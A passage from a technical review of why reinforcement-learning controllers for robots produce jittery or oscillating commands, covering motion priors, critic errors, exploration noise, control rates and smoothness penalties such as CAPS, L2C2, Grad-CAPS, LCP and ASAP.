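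r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²]

which is 1 when the discriminator takes the movement for a recording, 0.75 when its output is 0, and 0 when it is sure that the movement is the robot's. As training goes on, the robot's state changes come to resemble the recorded ones. The robot need not follow any particular clip, so it can still turn or change speed on command.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, tested whether a motion prior could replace hand-written reward terms. They used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, adapted to the body of the A1, a four-legged robot. The reward gave style a weight of 0.65 and following the commanded velocity a weight of 0.35. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on a reward that had 13 hand-written style terms, including penalties on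 torque and on changes of action, and with one trained on the task reward alone. Cost of transport is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed.

| Reward | Speed when commanded 0.4 / 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at those commands |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.42 / 1.61 | 14.03 / 5.18 |
| Task and 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 / 1.67 | 1.54 / 1.41 |
| Task and motion prior | 0.36 / 1.52 | 1.07 / 1.12 |

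With the task reward alone, the simulated robot moved by vibrating its legs at high speed. It tracked the commands well, but the motion was too violent to try on hardware. With the motion prior, the robot did not vibrate and used less energy than with the hand-written terms, although it walked somewhat slower than commanded. This policy also ran on the real A1.

Later humanoid work mostly keeps the hand-written reward terms and adds a motion prior. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid's legs to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. They used a prior for the first three gaits, but kept penalties on the first and second differences of the action and also filtered the commands. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*,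 likewise kept smoothness and effort terms alongside their prior.

One likely reason is that the discriminator in these systems takes the body's motion as input, not the motor commands. If the body's inertia absorbs rapid fluctuations in the commands, the movement still looks natural and the style reward stays high. The prior removed the A1's vibration because it was visible in the motion of the legs.

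Natural movement also may not be efficient for a robot. Choi and colleagues point out that human joint-power estimates include energy from elastic tendons, which the robot's motors have to supply. They added a curriculum that tilts gravity early in training, as if the robot were walking downhill, and removes the tilt later. Adding the curriculum to the motion prior cut the real robot's forward cost of transport by 16.3% compared with the prior alone. *ADP* (2026) similarly criticises priors based on body movement and proposes one based on dynamics.

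### When the reference is the problem

All of these methods need a good reference. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties with references too weak for any of the penalties to work well. Their own method instead corrects the proxy reward using preferences between pairs of runs, one from the learned policy and one from the reference. It outperformed the penalties, and it matched or beat the other methods they tested even when the reference was an untrained network. However, it uses extra information, since the preferences came from the simulator's true reward.

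Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that, even when the reference policy is learned from good demonstrations, KL penalties can make learning slow and unstable and the resulting policy suboptimal. This happened with common types of reference policy, and non-parametric ones fixed the problem in their tests.

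The penalty can also hold back a learner that could do much better than its reference. In the pandemic environment, the policy trained with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties scored −10.2, about a fifth of the way from the reference policy's score to that of the policy trained on the true reward. Wu and colleagues left the motion prior out for running and jumping because they expected it to suppress the large, fast movements that those gaits need. Their reason is plausible, but they compare goose-stepping with a prior to jumping without one, so the effect of the prior cannot be separated from that of the gait.

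The learner can also copy the reference's jitter. Suppose the reference picks +1 or −1 at random at every step. A policy that does the same incurs no KL penalty, while one that always outputs +1 incurs log 2, about 0.69, per step. Recorded motion can also add noise. Escontrela and colleagues computed joint velocities by differencing successive frames, which magnifies measurement error. At 30 frames a second, errors of 0.01 radians in opposite directions on successive frames produce a false velocity of 0.6 radians per second. Their robot's low energy use suggests that this did little harm, but designers should still check how smooth the reference is before training towards it.

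## How the learning process itself can produce oscillation

A learner can develop jitter even when it has no jittery reference to copy and its reward doesn't favour jitter. The clearest evidence comes from training an algorithm twice on the same reward, with and without a penalty on changes in the policy's output. Ahn and colleagues did this with PPO and SAC on five simulated tasks, and in all ten pairs the penalised policy was smoother and had a higher average return. With PPO on Ant, a four-legged walking robot, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell from 1.46 to 0.13 while the return rose from 1,411 to 2,973. With SAC on the pendulum task, the score fell by 70% and the return hardly changed.

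Some of these gains in return are smaller than the spread between runs, but the smoother policies only have to match the others to show that the reward on these tasks did not require oscillation. Ordinary training missed a smoother policy that was at least as good. The comparison does not show which part of training caused this. Researchers have suggested errors in the value estimates, weak gradients at the actuator's limits, jittery exploration, and control rates too high for the algorithm.

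### Errors in the value estimate

TD3 and SAC adjust the policy towards actions to which a learned critic assigns a high value. If the true value hardly depends on the action, a small error in the critic can move the peak of its estimate a long way. Suppose actions are limited to the range −1 to +1 and the true value in some state is −0.01(a − 0.2)², so the best action is 0.2. If the critic adds an error of 0.05a, its estimate peaks at 2.7 and the policy outputs +1. In a neighbouring state where the error is −0.05a, the estimate peaks at −2.3 and the policy outputs −1. A machine that moves between the two states receives a command that flips across the whole range. Neither action loses more than 0.015 of true value, so the rewards do little to correct the critic's error.

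Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) give this explanation for extreme outputs in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, and say that these outputs appear as jitter when the sensors are noisy. They present the explanation as background and do not test it.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured errors in the value and gradient estimates of PPO and its predecessor TRPO. On a two-legged walker, the value network fitted its training targets well but was off by about 50% from the true values. The paper also compared gradient estimates from about 2,000 samples, the usual number per update, with a near-exact gradient from ten million. The match was poor, especially on harder tasks and late in training, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative, but the agents still improved.

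PPO maximises a surrogate objective rather than the return itself. The surrogate uses data from the previous policy and multiplies each estimated advantage by the ratio of the new action probability to the old one. Ilyas and colleagues found that the surrogate tracked the true reward early in training, but that later steps often raised the surrogate and lowered the true reward. More data largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO. An update can therefore make a policy worse even when the reward is well specified. They did not measure oscillation, so their results do not show that such updates cause it.

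A test in *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) comes closer to isolating the fault because it uses a control problem with a known solution. The policy sometimes settled near the correct actions, but usually its outputs went to the limits of ±1,000 while the critic's loss grew. Training converged on the same problem when the learning rates were lower, so the extreme outputs came from the training. However, the outputs went to the limits rather than switching between them, so the test doesn't show that training causes oscillation.

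Differences between algorithms also suggest that the learning process contributes to oscillation. On a spacecraft-landing task, Mysore and colleagues measured smoothness scores (lower is smoother) of 37.9 for TD3 and 34.9 for DDPG, against 8.1 for SAC and 11.4 for PPO. TD3 and SAC earned nearly the same return, 271 and 278. They suspect that random policies such as SAC's explore better. SAC may also be smoother because it averages the critic's ratings over nearby actions, which reduces the harm from a narrow error in those ratings. The pattern did not appear on two other tasks. Settling the matter would require replacing the critic with accurate values, changing nothing else, and measuring smoothness. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the value network with nearly accurate values, but only to show that the gradients became less noisy.

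### Weak gradients at the limits

Motors have limits, so the network's raw output must be kept within them. Hard clipping gives no gradient beyond the limits, as with the high-gain policy in the tracking problem. Most current systems instead use a tanh curve, which never becomes completely flat. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines, gives this as the reason for using tanh. In *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026), one kind of policy often failed to train without tanh because too many of its actions were at the limits.

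The tanh curve still multiplies the critic's signal by 1 − a², which is 0.02 at an action of 0.99 and 0.0002 at 0.9999. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) reports that 46.4% of the raw actions sampled from a trained SAC policy gave a factor below 0.05, or squashed actions beyond about ±0.975.

Saturation also weakens the effect of exploration noise. If the raw output is 5, noise of ±1 moves the action only between 0.9993 and 0.99999, so the agent never tries moderate commands. *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) describes environments where raw outputs become very large and stay that way. Its method scales the outputs down whenever their average size exceeds 1. A raw output of 1 gives an action of 0.76, which noise can still change noticeably.

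These effects could explain why, as Mysore and colleagues observed, oscillation learned early acts like a local optimum. A policy that outputs only +1 and −1 receives little gradient and gathers no experience of the actions in between.

The most direct test does not support this explanation. Shamass argues that the tanh factor slows learning but does not change its end point, because it scales every contribution that passes through the action. When he restored the full gradient, his simulated cart was almost always at full thrust. When he restored it only for actions between 0.9 and 0.999, the cart reached its target from 58% of starting points, while unmodified SAC reached it from all of them. In a driving simulator, the restricted version did not clearly increase the return, and when it reduced collisions, the car usually left the road more often.

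But bang-bang control is best for the cart, so the test had no harmful switching to remove. A fairer test would start with a policy that already flips between +1 and −1 in the one-dimensional tracking problem, where moderate commands are best, and check whether a stronger gradient moves it toward them. For now, the idea that saturation preserves early switching is a conjecture.

### Exploration by jitter

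Standard exploration adds an independent random number to each command. These numbers largely cancel over successive steps, so they shake the machine hard but explore little. For example, if each action moves an arm by a random amount of typical size 1 unit, after 50 steps the arm is typically about 7 units from where it started. If each action moved it 1 unit in the same direction, it would end up 50 units away.

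State-dependent exploration replaces the random number with a random function of the state. In the generalised form, gSDE, which Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, developed for neural networks, the action is

a = μ(s) + θ·z(s)

where μ(s) is the policy's noise-free output, z(s) is the activity of the network's last hidden layer and θ is a matrix of random numbers. The algorithm keeps θ fixed for n steps and then draws a new one. While θ is fixed, the same state always gives the same action, so the robot behaves as if it were following a slightly different policy. With n = 1, the noise is again fresh at every step.

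Raffin and colleagues compared types of noise using SAC on four simulated walking and running tasks. Each cell below gives the return of the noise-free policy, then the roughness of the commands during training, on a scale from 0 for a constant command to 100 for one that jumps between its limits at every step.

| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2,562 / 2.6 | 2,600 / 2.0 | 1,661 / 1.8 | 2,216 / 1.8 |
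| Independent noise | 2,994 / 4.8 | 3,394 / 5.1 | 2,434 / 3.6 | 2,225 / 3.6 |
| Time-correlated noise | 2,692 / 2.9 | 2,849 / 2.3 | 2,200 / 2.1 | 2,089 / 2.0 |
| gSDE, new θ every 8 steps | 2,850 / 4.1 | 3,459 / 3.9 | 2,646 / 2.4 | 2,341 / 2.5 |
| gSDE, new θ every 64 steps | 2,970 / 3.5 | 3,160 / 3.5 | 2,476 / 2.0 | 2,324 / 2.3 |

gSDE reduced roughness with little or no loss of return, while the time-correlated noise was smoother but earned less. The runs without noise are useful for a different reason. They were still about 40 to 55% as rough as the runs with independent noise, so much of the movement in the commands came from the policy itself. Some of that movement is the gait the task needs.

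Raffin and colleagues had to stop training a real four-tendon robot neck with independent noise because the rapid commands were damaging the tendons. They then trained one policy with gSDE and another with independent noise smoothed by a filter, for two hours each. In a later test, the gSDE policy's jitter was 0.20 degrees per step, compared with 0.38 for the policy trained with filtered noise and 0.16 for a hand-built controller. This is rare evidence that how a robot explores affects the smoothness of the final policy. However, the filter could have caused the difference, and the reward also included a small smoothness penalty.

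Coloured noise is a simpler way to correlate exploration over time. Its power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, with β = 0 for white (independent) noise, 1 for pink and 2 for red. A program generates it by drawing random frequency components, multiplying each by f^(−β/2), converting the result into a time series and rescaling it. The noise at any single moment has the same distribution as white noise, but it changes more slowly as β increases.

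In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) ran SAC 6,000 times on four simulated robot-arm and robot-hand tasks. When noise alone drove the arm, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise and 61.4 centimetres with red noise, and the red-noise commands were 19 times less jerky. During training, pink noise reduced jerk to 53% of the white-noise level, gSDE to 44% and red noise to 32%. No type of noise gave significantly higher final success than white noise. gSDE learned most slowly, but López and Cruz redrew its random numbers only once per episode, much less often than Raffin and colleagues did in their best runs.

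The best colour depends on the setting. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) found β = 0.5 best on average, since PPO relies on data resembling what the current policy would produce. In *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026), López, Ernst and colleagues raised β during training, following a pattern they measured in babies' movements, and learning was sometimes faster. López and Cruz found that the colour at the end of training made no difference to learning, so a designer can switch to red noise late in training to reduce wear on the hardware.

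The deployed policy runs without this noise, but it learned from data that the noise helped produce. When small random pushes cancel out, an untrained agent is more likely to find reward through large commands. In a test by Seyde and colleagues, a simulated point mass limited to extreme commands explored the widest area, though such commands could make it harder to settle at the best spot. It is still unclear whether ordinary policies pick up extreme commands in this way and keep them, because López and Cruz measured jerk only during training.

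### Control rates that are too high

A faster control loop should allow finer control, but each action then lasts for less time and has less effect. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, worked out what this does to the critic. Over a time step δ, an action changes the immediate reward and the next state only by amounts proportional to δ. For smooth dynamics and value functions, therefore,

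Q(s, a) = V(s) + (a term proportional to δ).

Suppose one action is better than another by 1 unit of return for every second it lasts. The two Q-values differ by 0.1 at 10 Hz, but by only 0.002 at 500 Hz. A critic with an error of 0.02 ranks the actions correctly at 10 Hz, but its ranking at 500 Hz is mostly noise. So raising the control rate makes the value errors described above more harmful. In their experiments, as the time step shrank, DDPG's return fell on two walking and running tasks and became more variable on the pendulum.

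One remedy is to learn V(s) and the rescaled advantage (Q − V)/δ separately, where δ is the time step, with learning rates proportional to δ. Unlike Q − V, the rescaled advantage does not vanish as δ shrinks. The method was much less sensitive to the time step on three of five tasks, but not clearly so on HalfCheetah.

PPO and similar methods use the advantage differently, but Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a related result for the basic policy gradient. If chance affects the return even when the exploration noise is held fixed, the variance of the gradient estimate is at least

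T·c / (δ·σ²)

where T is the length of the episode in seconds, c is the smallest variance that chance adds to the return, and σ is the smallest spread of the exploration noise. Each step adds an independent random term to the estimate, and a shorter step means more terms. Going from 50 to 500 Hz raises this lower limit tenfold. Practical algorithms include corrections that reduce the variance, but Park and colleagues expect it to keep growing with the control rate unless the learner also uses more data.

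One remedy is to hold each action for several steps. In earlier methods, the policy chose an action and a duration, so the controller couldn't react to unexpected events until that duration ended. Park and colleagues' policy instead chooses an action and a distance d, and repeats the action until the state is further than d from where it was when the action began. When balancing a pole, the policy learned to use a large d at low speed and a small one at high speed. Park and colleagues tested time steps from 0.5 to 50 milliseconds on eight simulated tasks. Ordinary PPO and TRPO deteriorated at the shortest steps, while the versions with repetition mostly did not. *TARC* (2025) returns to choosing durations and gives the policy a fixed penalty for each new decision.

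Repeating actions limits how often a command can change, but each change can still be large. Park and colleagues measured return rather than smoothness. Deciding less often can also hurt performance, as in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), where most of the controllers did clearly worse when the decision rate fell from 31 to 8 Hz.

Later theoretical work suggests that particular algorithms cause the problem, rather than fast control itself. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some standard methods become unstable at high control rates, and it studies methods designed in continuous time. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, prove that, for one class of systems, a value-based learner's total shortfall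 from the best policy grows only about logarithmically with the number of episodes, at a rate that does not worsen as the time step shrinks.

The best evidence that a higher action rate produces jitter comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) trained robot policies on demonstrations. Two kinds of model developed pronounced jitter when trained on actions at 60 Hz instead of 15 Hz, while a third improved. Training used no reward, so learning alone can produce jitter at high rates. However, the arguments of Tallec and Park cannot explain this result, because the policies also had no critic or policy gradient. A direct test of those arguments would train the same reinforcement learner at several rates and measure its oscillation in cycles per second.

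### Why exact solvers also switch

Exact solvers, which make no learning errors, also find bang-bang control, as value iteration did for the pendulum without an action cost. Extreme commands on such a task can therefore occur without learning error. In the exact solutions, however, switching serves the task, as with the cart's single reversal, whereas the agents in the one-dimensional tracking problem kept switching back and forth around the target. The number of reversals while the machine should be at rest is therefore better evidence of a learning fault than the number of extreme commands.

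Learners can also stop switching when they should, as Seyde and colleagues' Gaussian policy did after swinging the pole up on the cart-pole task. The action cost clearly favoured stopping, which suggests that learning faults matter most when the reward barely distinguishes smooth control from rough. But in Ahn and colleagues' Ant result, ordinary PPO did not find a smoother policy that earned about twice the return, so these faults can also matter when the reward clearly favours smooth control.

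## Penalising the policy directly during training

If training produces jitter that the reward does not call for, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and add a smoothness penalty to the policy network's training objective. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen describe such jitter in *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*. They used TD3 to train five policies to overtake a slow car on a simulated three-lane highway, with the same reward but different random seeds. All five overtook correctly, two of them smoothly, but the lateral commands of the other three oscillated rapidly. During training, the oscillation appeared and disappeared within a few episodes.

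### How it differs from a cost in the reward

Their remedy, smoothed TD3, changes what the policy minimises. In its simplest form, the new objective is

−E[Q(s, μ(s))] + λ · E[‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²]

where μ(s) is the policy's noise-free action in state s, s′ is the next state, λ is the weight of the penalty and E is the average over stored transitions.

An action-rate penalty in the reward affects the policy only through the critic's estimate of Q. The critic has to learn from experience how each action affects the future total of the penalty, and the policy then follows the critic's gradient. De Cooman and colleagues point out that this takes many samples and that the critic, being an approximation, may never capture the smoothness penalty. A penalty placed in the policy's objective instead depends only on two outputs of the policy network, so the training software can differentiate it directly.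 Mysore and colleagues bypass the value function for the same reason, citing Ilyas and colleagues' finding that the objective a learner optimises can diverge from the true return.

A penalty in the policy's objective does not account for how current actions affect later states. Suppose a car is approaching a red light. If the reward penalises abrupt braking, braking early earns a higher return, and a good critic will push the policy towards it. A penalty in the policy's objective treats the recorded states as fixed. It makes the commands in consecutive states more alike, but its gradient does not reflect that braking now would make hard braking later unnecessary.

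Exploration noise also does not affect the direct penalty, which compares noise-free actions. An action-rate penalty in the reward usually applies to the actions the learner takes, including the noise. If each command contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the squared difference between consecutive commands averages 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, even when the policy's output is constant. A learner that controls its own randomness can reduce this penalty by exploring less. Because the direct penalty compares the policy's outputs in two states, the policy does not need to observe its previous action.

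The appropriate weight λ still depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies Q by 10, which reduces the penalty's influence relative to Q to a tenth. De Cooman and colleagues therefore recommend normalising the reward first. They also describe a variant that compares μ(s′) with the stored action instead of μ(s). The stored action is a less exact target because it contains exploration noise and may come from an older policy.

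### Separating motion from noise

A bound that Ahn and colleagues use shows which property of the policy each penalty controls. Let J be the policy's Jacobian, the table of slopes of each action component with respect to each component of the observation. The controller observes o = s + n, the true state plus sensor noise. By the chain rule, the action changes at the rate

da/dt = J(o) · ds/dt + J(o) · dn/dt.

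The norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch any vector, so

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J(o) · ds/dt‖ + ‖J(o)‖ · ‖dn/dt‖.

The state's contribution depends only on the policy's slope in the direction the machine is moving. Temporal smoothness means that this slope is small. Noise can point in any direction, so limiting its contribution requires a small slope in every direction, which is spatial smoothness.

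Suppose a policy has one action and two observations, and the action's slopes with respect to them are 0.1 and 5. If only the first observation is changing, at 2 units per second, the command changes at 0.2 per second. If noise also makes the second observation change at 0.4 units per second, it can add 5 × 0.4 = 2 per second to the command's rate of change, ten times as much. A controller can therefore run smoothly in a noiseless simulator and still shake on a real machine.

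A small ‖J‖ would ensure both kinds of smoothness, because the motion contributes at most ‖J‖ · ‖ds/dt‖. But this limit is much looser, and in the example it allows a total rate of 5 × (2 + 0.4) = 12 instead of 2.2. Methods that rely on this limit restrict the policy in every direction, including those where the task needs a strong response.

The penalties below approximate these quantities at sampled states. They add computation during training but none when the controller runs. Some network designs, such as LipsNet, instead limit the Jacobian inside the network and have to compute it every time the controller acts.

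### Nearby states: a worst case or a random sample

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, penalise the largest change of action within a small radius r of each state. For a policy without randomness, the penalty in their method, SR²L, is

E[ max ‖μ(s) − μ(s̃)‖² ], with the maximum over all s̃ such that ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ r.

For a stochastic policy, the penalty uses the average of the KL divergences in each direction between the action distributions at s and s̃, instead of the squared distance. If the distributions are Gaussians with means μ(s) and μ(s̃) and the same standard deviation σ, this average is proportional to ‖μ(s) − μ(s̃)‖²/σ².

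They mainly wanted to train policies with less data. Physical systems usually change smoothly from state to state, so excluding very uneven policies leaves the learner fewer to search through. They also wanted the policies to tolerate measurement errors, including errors chosen to do the most harm.

No formula gives the maximum, so the algorithm searches for it. It starts from a small random shift of the state, because the squared difference in action has zero slope at the original state. It then moves the shift in the direction that changes the action most, and pulls it back if it leaves the radius. After ten such steps, the policy update reduces the difference between the actions at the original and shifted states. The search makes SR²L computationally intensive, because every policy update needs ten additional rounds of gradient calculation.

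In simulation, SR²L raised the average return of TRPO on four tasks, and return fell more slowly as observation noise increased. A variant that smoothed DDPG's critic instead of its policy also helped. Mysore and colleagues note that the study does not measure whether the resulting commands were smoother.

Their own method, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), replaces the search with a single random neighbour and adds a comparison with the next state. It maximises

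J(θ) − λ_T · ‖μ(s_t) − μ(s_t₊₁)‖ − λ_S · ‖μ(s_t) − μ(s̄_t)‖

Here J(θ) is the ordinary training objective, not the Jacobian, and s̄_t is drawn from a normal distribution centred on s_t, with a standard deviation that the designer sets according to the expected measurement noise. Mysore and colleagues expected that spatial smoothness alone would not stop oscillation, and that temporal smoothness alone would not transfer to a machine that differs from its simulator.

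For example, a controller for two motors might output (0.6, −0.2) in the current state, (0.3, 0.2) in the next state and (0.54, −0.12) in the randomly sampled nearby state. The temporal distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the spatial distance is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1. With λ_T = 0.1 and λ_S = 0.5, each term subtracts 0.05 from the objective, for a total of 0.10.

In the one-dimensional tracking problem, the two-valued policy has a temporal distance of 2 at every step. The ideal policy a = s, starting from an error of 0.3, has a temporal distance of 0.3 at one step and zero after that. This fits the earlier result that CAPS moved the learned policy towards the ideal line.

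CAPS penalises distances rather than squared distances, so the penalty's gradient is as strong for a tiny difference between actions as for a large one. This helps remove faint jitter but also suppresses small useful corrections. A constant output makes both terms zero, so too large a weight produces a controller that hardly reacts. The method evaluates the policy at two additional states for each sample and has three settings to tune.

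### A penalty on the size of the command

A drone that holds its motors at full thrust incurs no penalty from either CAPS term. Yu and Lee (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV*, found that agents trained with CAPS sometimes used excessive thrust to remove position and heading errors quickly. They added

λ_M · ‖μ(s) − ā‖

where ā is the command for steady hovering. For their 2.15-kilogram drone, each rotor has to carry a quarter of the weight, so the penalty pulls each thrust towards about 5.3 newtons. An ordinary effort penalty would pull it towards zero, at which the drone falls.

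The magnitude term works like the reference policies discussed earlier, with the same reference action in every state. Yu and Lee expect it to speed up learning too, because it narrows the range of actions to explore. The term adds one more weight and almost no computation.

Yu and Lee (2025) kept all three terms in a later paper that included real flights, *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, with weights of 0.4 for temporal smoothness, 0.3 for spatial smoothness and 0.6 for magnitude. The flights compared network designs that exploit the drone's symmetries. They did not compare training with and without the penalties, so they show only that using the three penalties together is compatible with accurate flight.

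### A neighbourhood that follows the motion

CAPS draws its neighbours from a bell curve of the same width everywhere, which demands the same smoothness in all states. *L2C2* (2022), short for "locally Lipschitz continuous constraint", instead sets the size of the neighbourhood by how far the state moves in one step:

s̃ = s + (s′ − s) ⊙ u

where each component of u is a random number between −1 and 1 and ⊙ multiplies component by component. If a robot's position changes by 0.2 and its speed by 0.01, the neighbours differ from s by at most 0.2 in position and 0.01 in speed. The next state lies at a corner of this box, so the penalty has a temporal element as well as a spatial one.

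A Lipschitz limit concerns the change in output divided by the change in input. L2C2 imitates this ratio by multiplying the difference between the two action distributions by the weight

w = λ / (max|u_i| + ν).

The designer chooses a scale for the neighbourhood and lower and upper limits for the weight w, and these limits fix λ and ν. Close neighbours count more than distant ones. The method can smooth the value function in the same way, and it evaluates each smoothed network at one extra state per sample. In four simulated tasks with noisy observations, it matched or exceeded the task performance of conventional methods.

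Because the neighbourhood is tied to the motion, it shrinks to a point when a machine rests at its target in a noiseless simulator and s′ equals s. The penalty then has no effect, although sensor noise can make a real machine shake when it should be at rest there.

Several robotics projects use a simpler version, with a constant weight, a squared difference of mean actions and one random number for all components. According to Kobayashi and Yamanaka, it is popular because the original is cumbersome and gives little smoothing. The simpler version samples only states on the line through s and s′, so it mainly imposes temporal smoothness.

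### Allowing steady change

The temporal term of CAPS treats a zigzag and a steady turn alike if the individual steps are equally large. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* introduces Grad-CAPS, which penalises the difference between consecutive changes:

‖Δa_t − Δa_t₊₁‖, where Δa_t = a_t − a_t₋₁.

This is the second difference from the section on rewards, applied to the policy's outputs, so a steady rise incurs no penalty. But small first differences always give small second differences, so the learner can still lower the penalty by slowing every change. To prevent this, the researchers divide the second difference by the displacement δ, the net change over the two steps. The table shows their examples.

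| Two consecutive changes | Sum of their sizes | Second difference | Second difference divided by displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15, −10 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| +3, −2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +15, +10 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| +3, +2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

After division, the penalty depends on the shape of the sequence rather than its scale, so shrinking a zigzag no longer reduces the penalty, but straightening it does.

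The researchers use a weaker loss than this, because dividing by a displacement near zero would give very large values. They multiply by tanh(1/δ) instead of 1/δ, which limits the factor to 1. If a single command ranges from −1 to 1, the displacement is at most 2, so the factor lies between 0.46 and 1. The normalisation can then change the penalty by little more than a factor of two, so for commands on this scale the method is close to a plain second-difference penalty.

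Grad-CAPS needs three consecutive states, but algorithms that reuse stored data usually keep only pairs, so they have to store one more. The researchers leave out the spatial term because they read the CAPS experiments as showing that it contributes less to smoothness.

### Penalising the slope itself

Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP), a method developed for walking humanoids, need no neighbourhood. As Kobayashi and Yamanaka describe it, the penalty is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the action with respect to the state:

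E[ ‖∇s log π(a | s)‖² ]

For a bell-curve policy with a fixed width σ, the gradient is J(s)ᵀ(a − μ(s))/σ². The squared deviations of the random action average σ² in each component, so the penalty works out as

(sum of the squared entries of J(s)) / σ².

The sum of the squared entries of J is never less than ‖J‖². LCP's penalty on this sum therefore discourages large values of ‖J‖, the factor that multiplies noise in the bound. The designer sets only one weight, but the training software must differentiate a gradient, and computing these second derivatives takes more time and memory.

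LCP penalises the policy's slope only at sampled states, so it can miss a jump between them. In the tracking problem, the two-valued policy alternates between two errors, and its slope is zero at both. LCP would therefore assign it no penalty, even though its output flips across its whole range at every step and the temporal distance in CAPS is at its maximum. A real network has a steep but finite slope around zero error, which LCP can detect only if training samples land there.

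The penalty has another weakness if the learner can adjust the width σ, because doubling σ cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the mean action any smoother. SR²L has the same weakness when the policy is stochastic.

### Predicting the action from the preceding state

CAPS and L2C2 generate neighbouring states, some of which the machine may never reach because, for instance, a robot's joint angles and foot positions cannot vary independently. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) uses only recorded states. Its method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both can follow from the same preceding state.

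They first show that such states lie close together. Write the dynamics as s_t = T(s_t₋₁, a_t₋₁, ξ), where ξ is a random disturbance no larger than b. Suppose changing the disturbance by some amount moves the next state by at most K times that amount. Two disturbances can differ by at most 2b, so two possible next states can differ by at most 2Kb.

The ideal penalty would compare the action in s_t with the average action over all states that could have followed s_t₋₁. A recording contains only one of them, so ASAP adds a second output to the policy network, P(s_t₋₁), which learns to predict the next action from the preceding state. Training uses two losses:

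L_S = ‖μ(s_t) − P(s_t₋₁)‖², which adjusts only μ

L_P = ‖P(s_t₋₁) − μ(s_t)‖², which adjusts only P

The two formulas have the same value but update different outputs, so each can have its own weight. The average is the prediction that minimises squared error, so P approaches the average action that the ideal penalty requires, and L_S pulls each action towards that average.

ASAP also includes a squared version of the Grad-CAPS penalty. This version divides by the tanh of the displacement, so the penalty still grows very large when a command returns to its starting value. ASAP therefore penalises a zigzag much more heavily than the capped form in Grad-CAPS does.

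The method needs three weights, an extra output during training and, for its second differences, three consecutive states. The policy keeps changing while P learns to predict it, which can slow learning or reduce the return. For PPO, Kwak and Hwang suggest collecting more data from each version of the policy and lowering the weight on L_P. The spatial penalty also depends on randomness in the next state, which in a noiseless simulator comes only from exploration noise in the previous action.

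### Three repairs to L2C2

Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute the original L2C2's weak smoothing to three faults in its implementation, all of which they fix in L2C2-v2.

One fault lies in the weight w. It falls to its lower limit as the largest component of u approaches 1, which nearly always happens when there are many components. With 20 components, the largest averages 20/21, or 0.95. If the designer allows weights from 0.0001 to 0.01, the average is only about 5% above the minimum. The repair raises the largest component to a power η that grows with the number of components:

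w = λ / ((max|u_i|)^η + ν)

With 20 components and these limits, η is about 18. Kobayashi and Yamanaka choose η to make the average weight about 0.001, but they leave ν out of their derivation. Including ν gives an average of about 0.0004, which is four times the minimum instead of ten times.

The measure of difference between the two action distributions also contributed to the problem. The original uses the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 0.1 and means 0.2 apart, its square is 0.39. With means 2 apart, it is almost exactly 1 and hardly changes if the means move a little closer, so the gradient almost disappears for the largest jumps. The KL divergence is 2 and 200 in the same two cases, and its gradient keeps growing with the distance between the means.

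L2C2-v2 estimates the KL divergence from one sampled action a, with p = π(a | s̃) and q = π(a | s), as

ln(p/q) + q/p − 1.

The added term, q/p − 1, averages to zero over actions drawn from π(· | s̃), so the expected value is still the KL divergence. The sum is never negative, because x − 1 is never smaller than ln x. The usual estimate, ln(p/q), can be negative for a single sample, which would interfere with the last repair.

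That repair concerns how training combines the penalties from a batch of samples. A Lipschitz limit is a statement about the worst case, but the original takes the average, which spends effort on states where the policy is already smooth. L2C2-v2 uses

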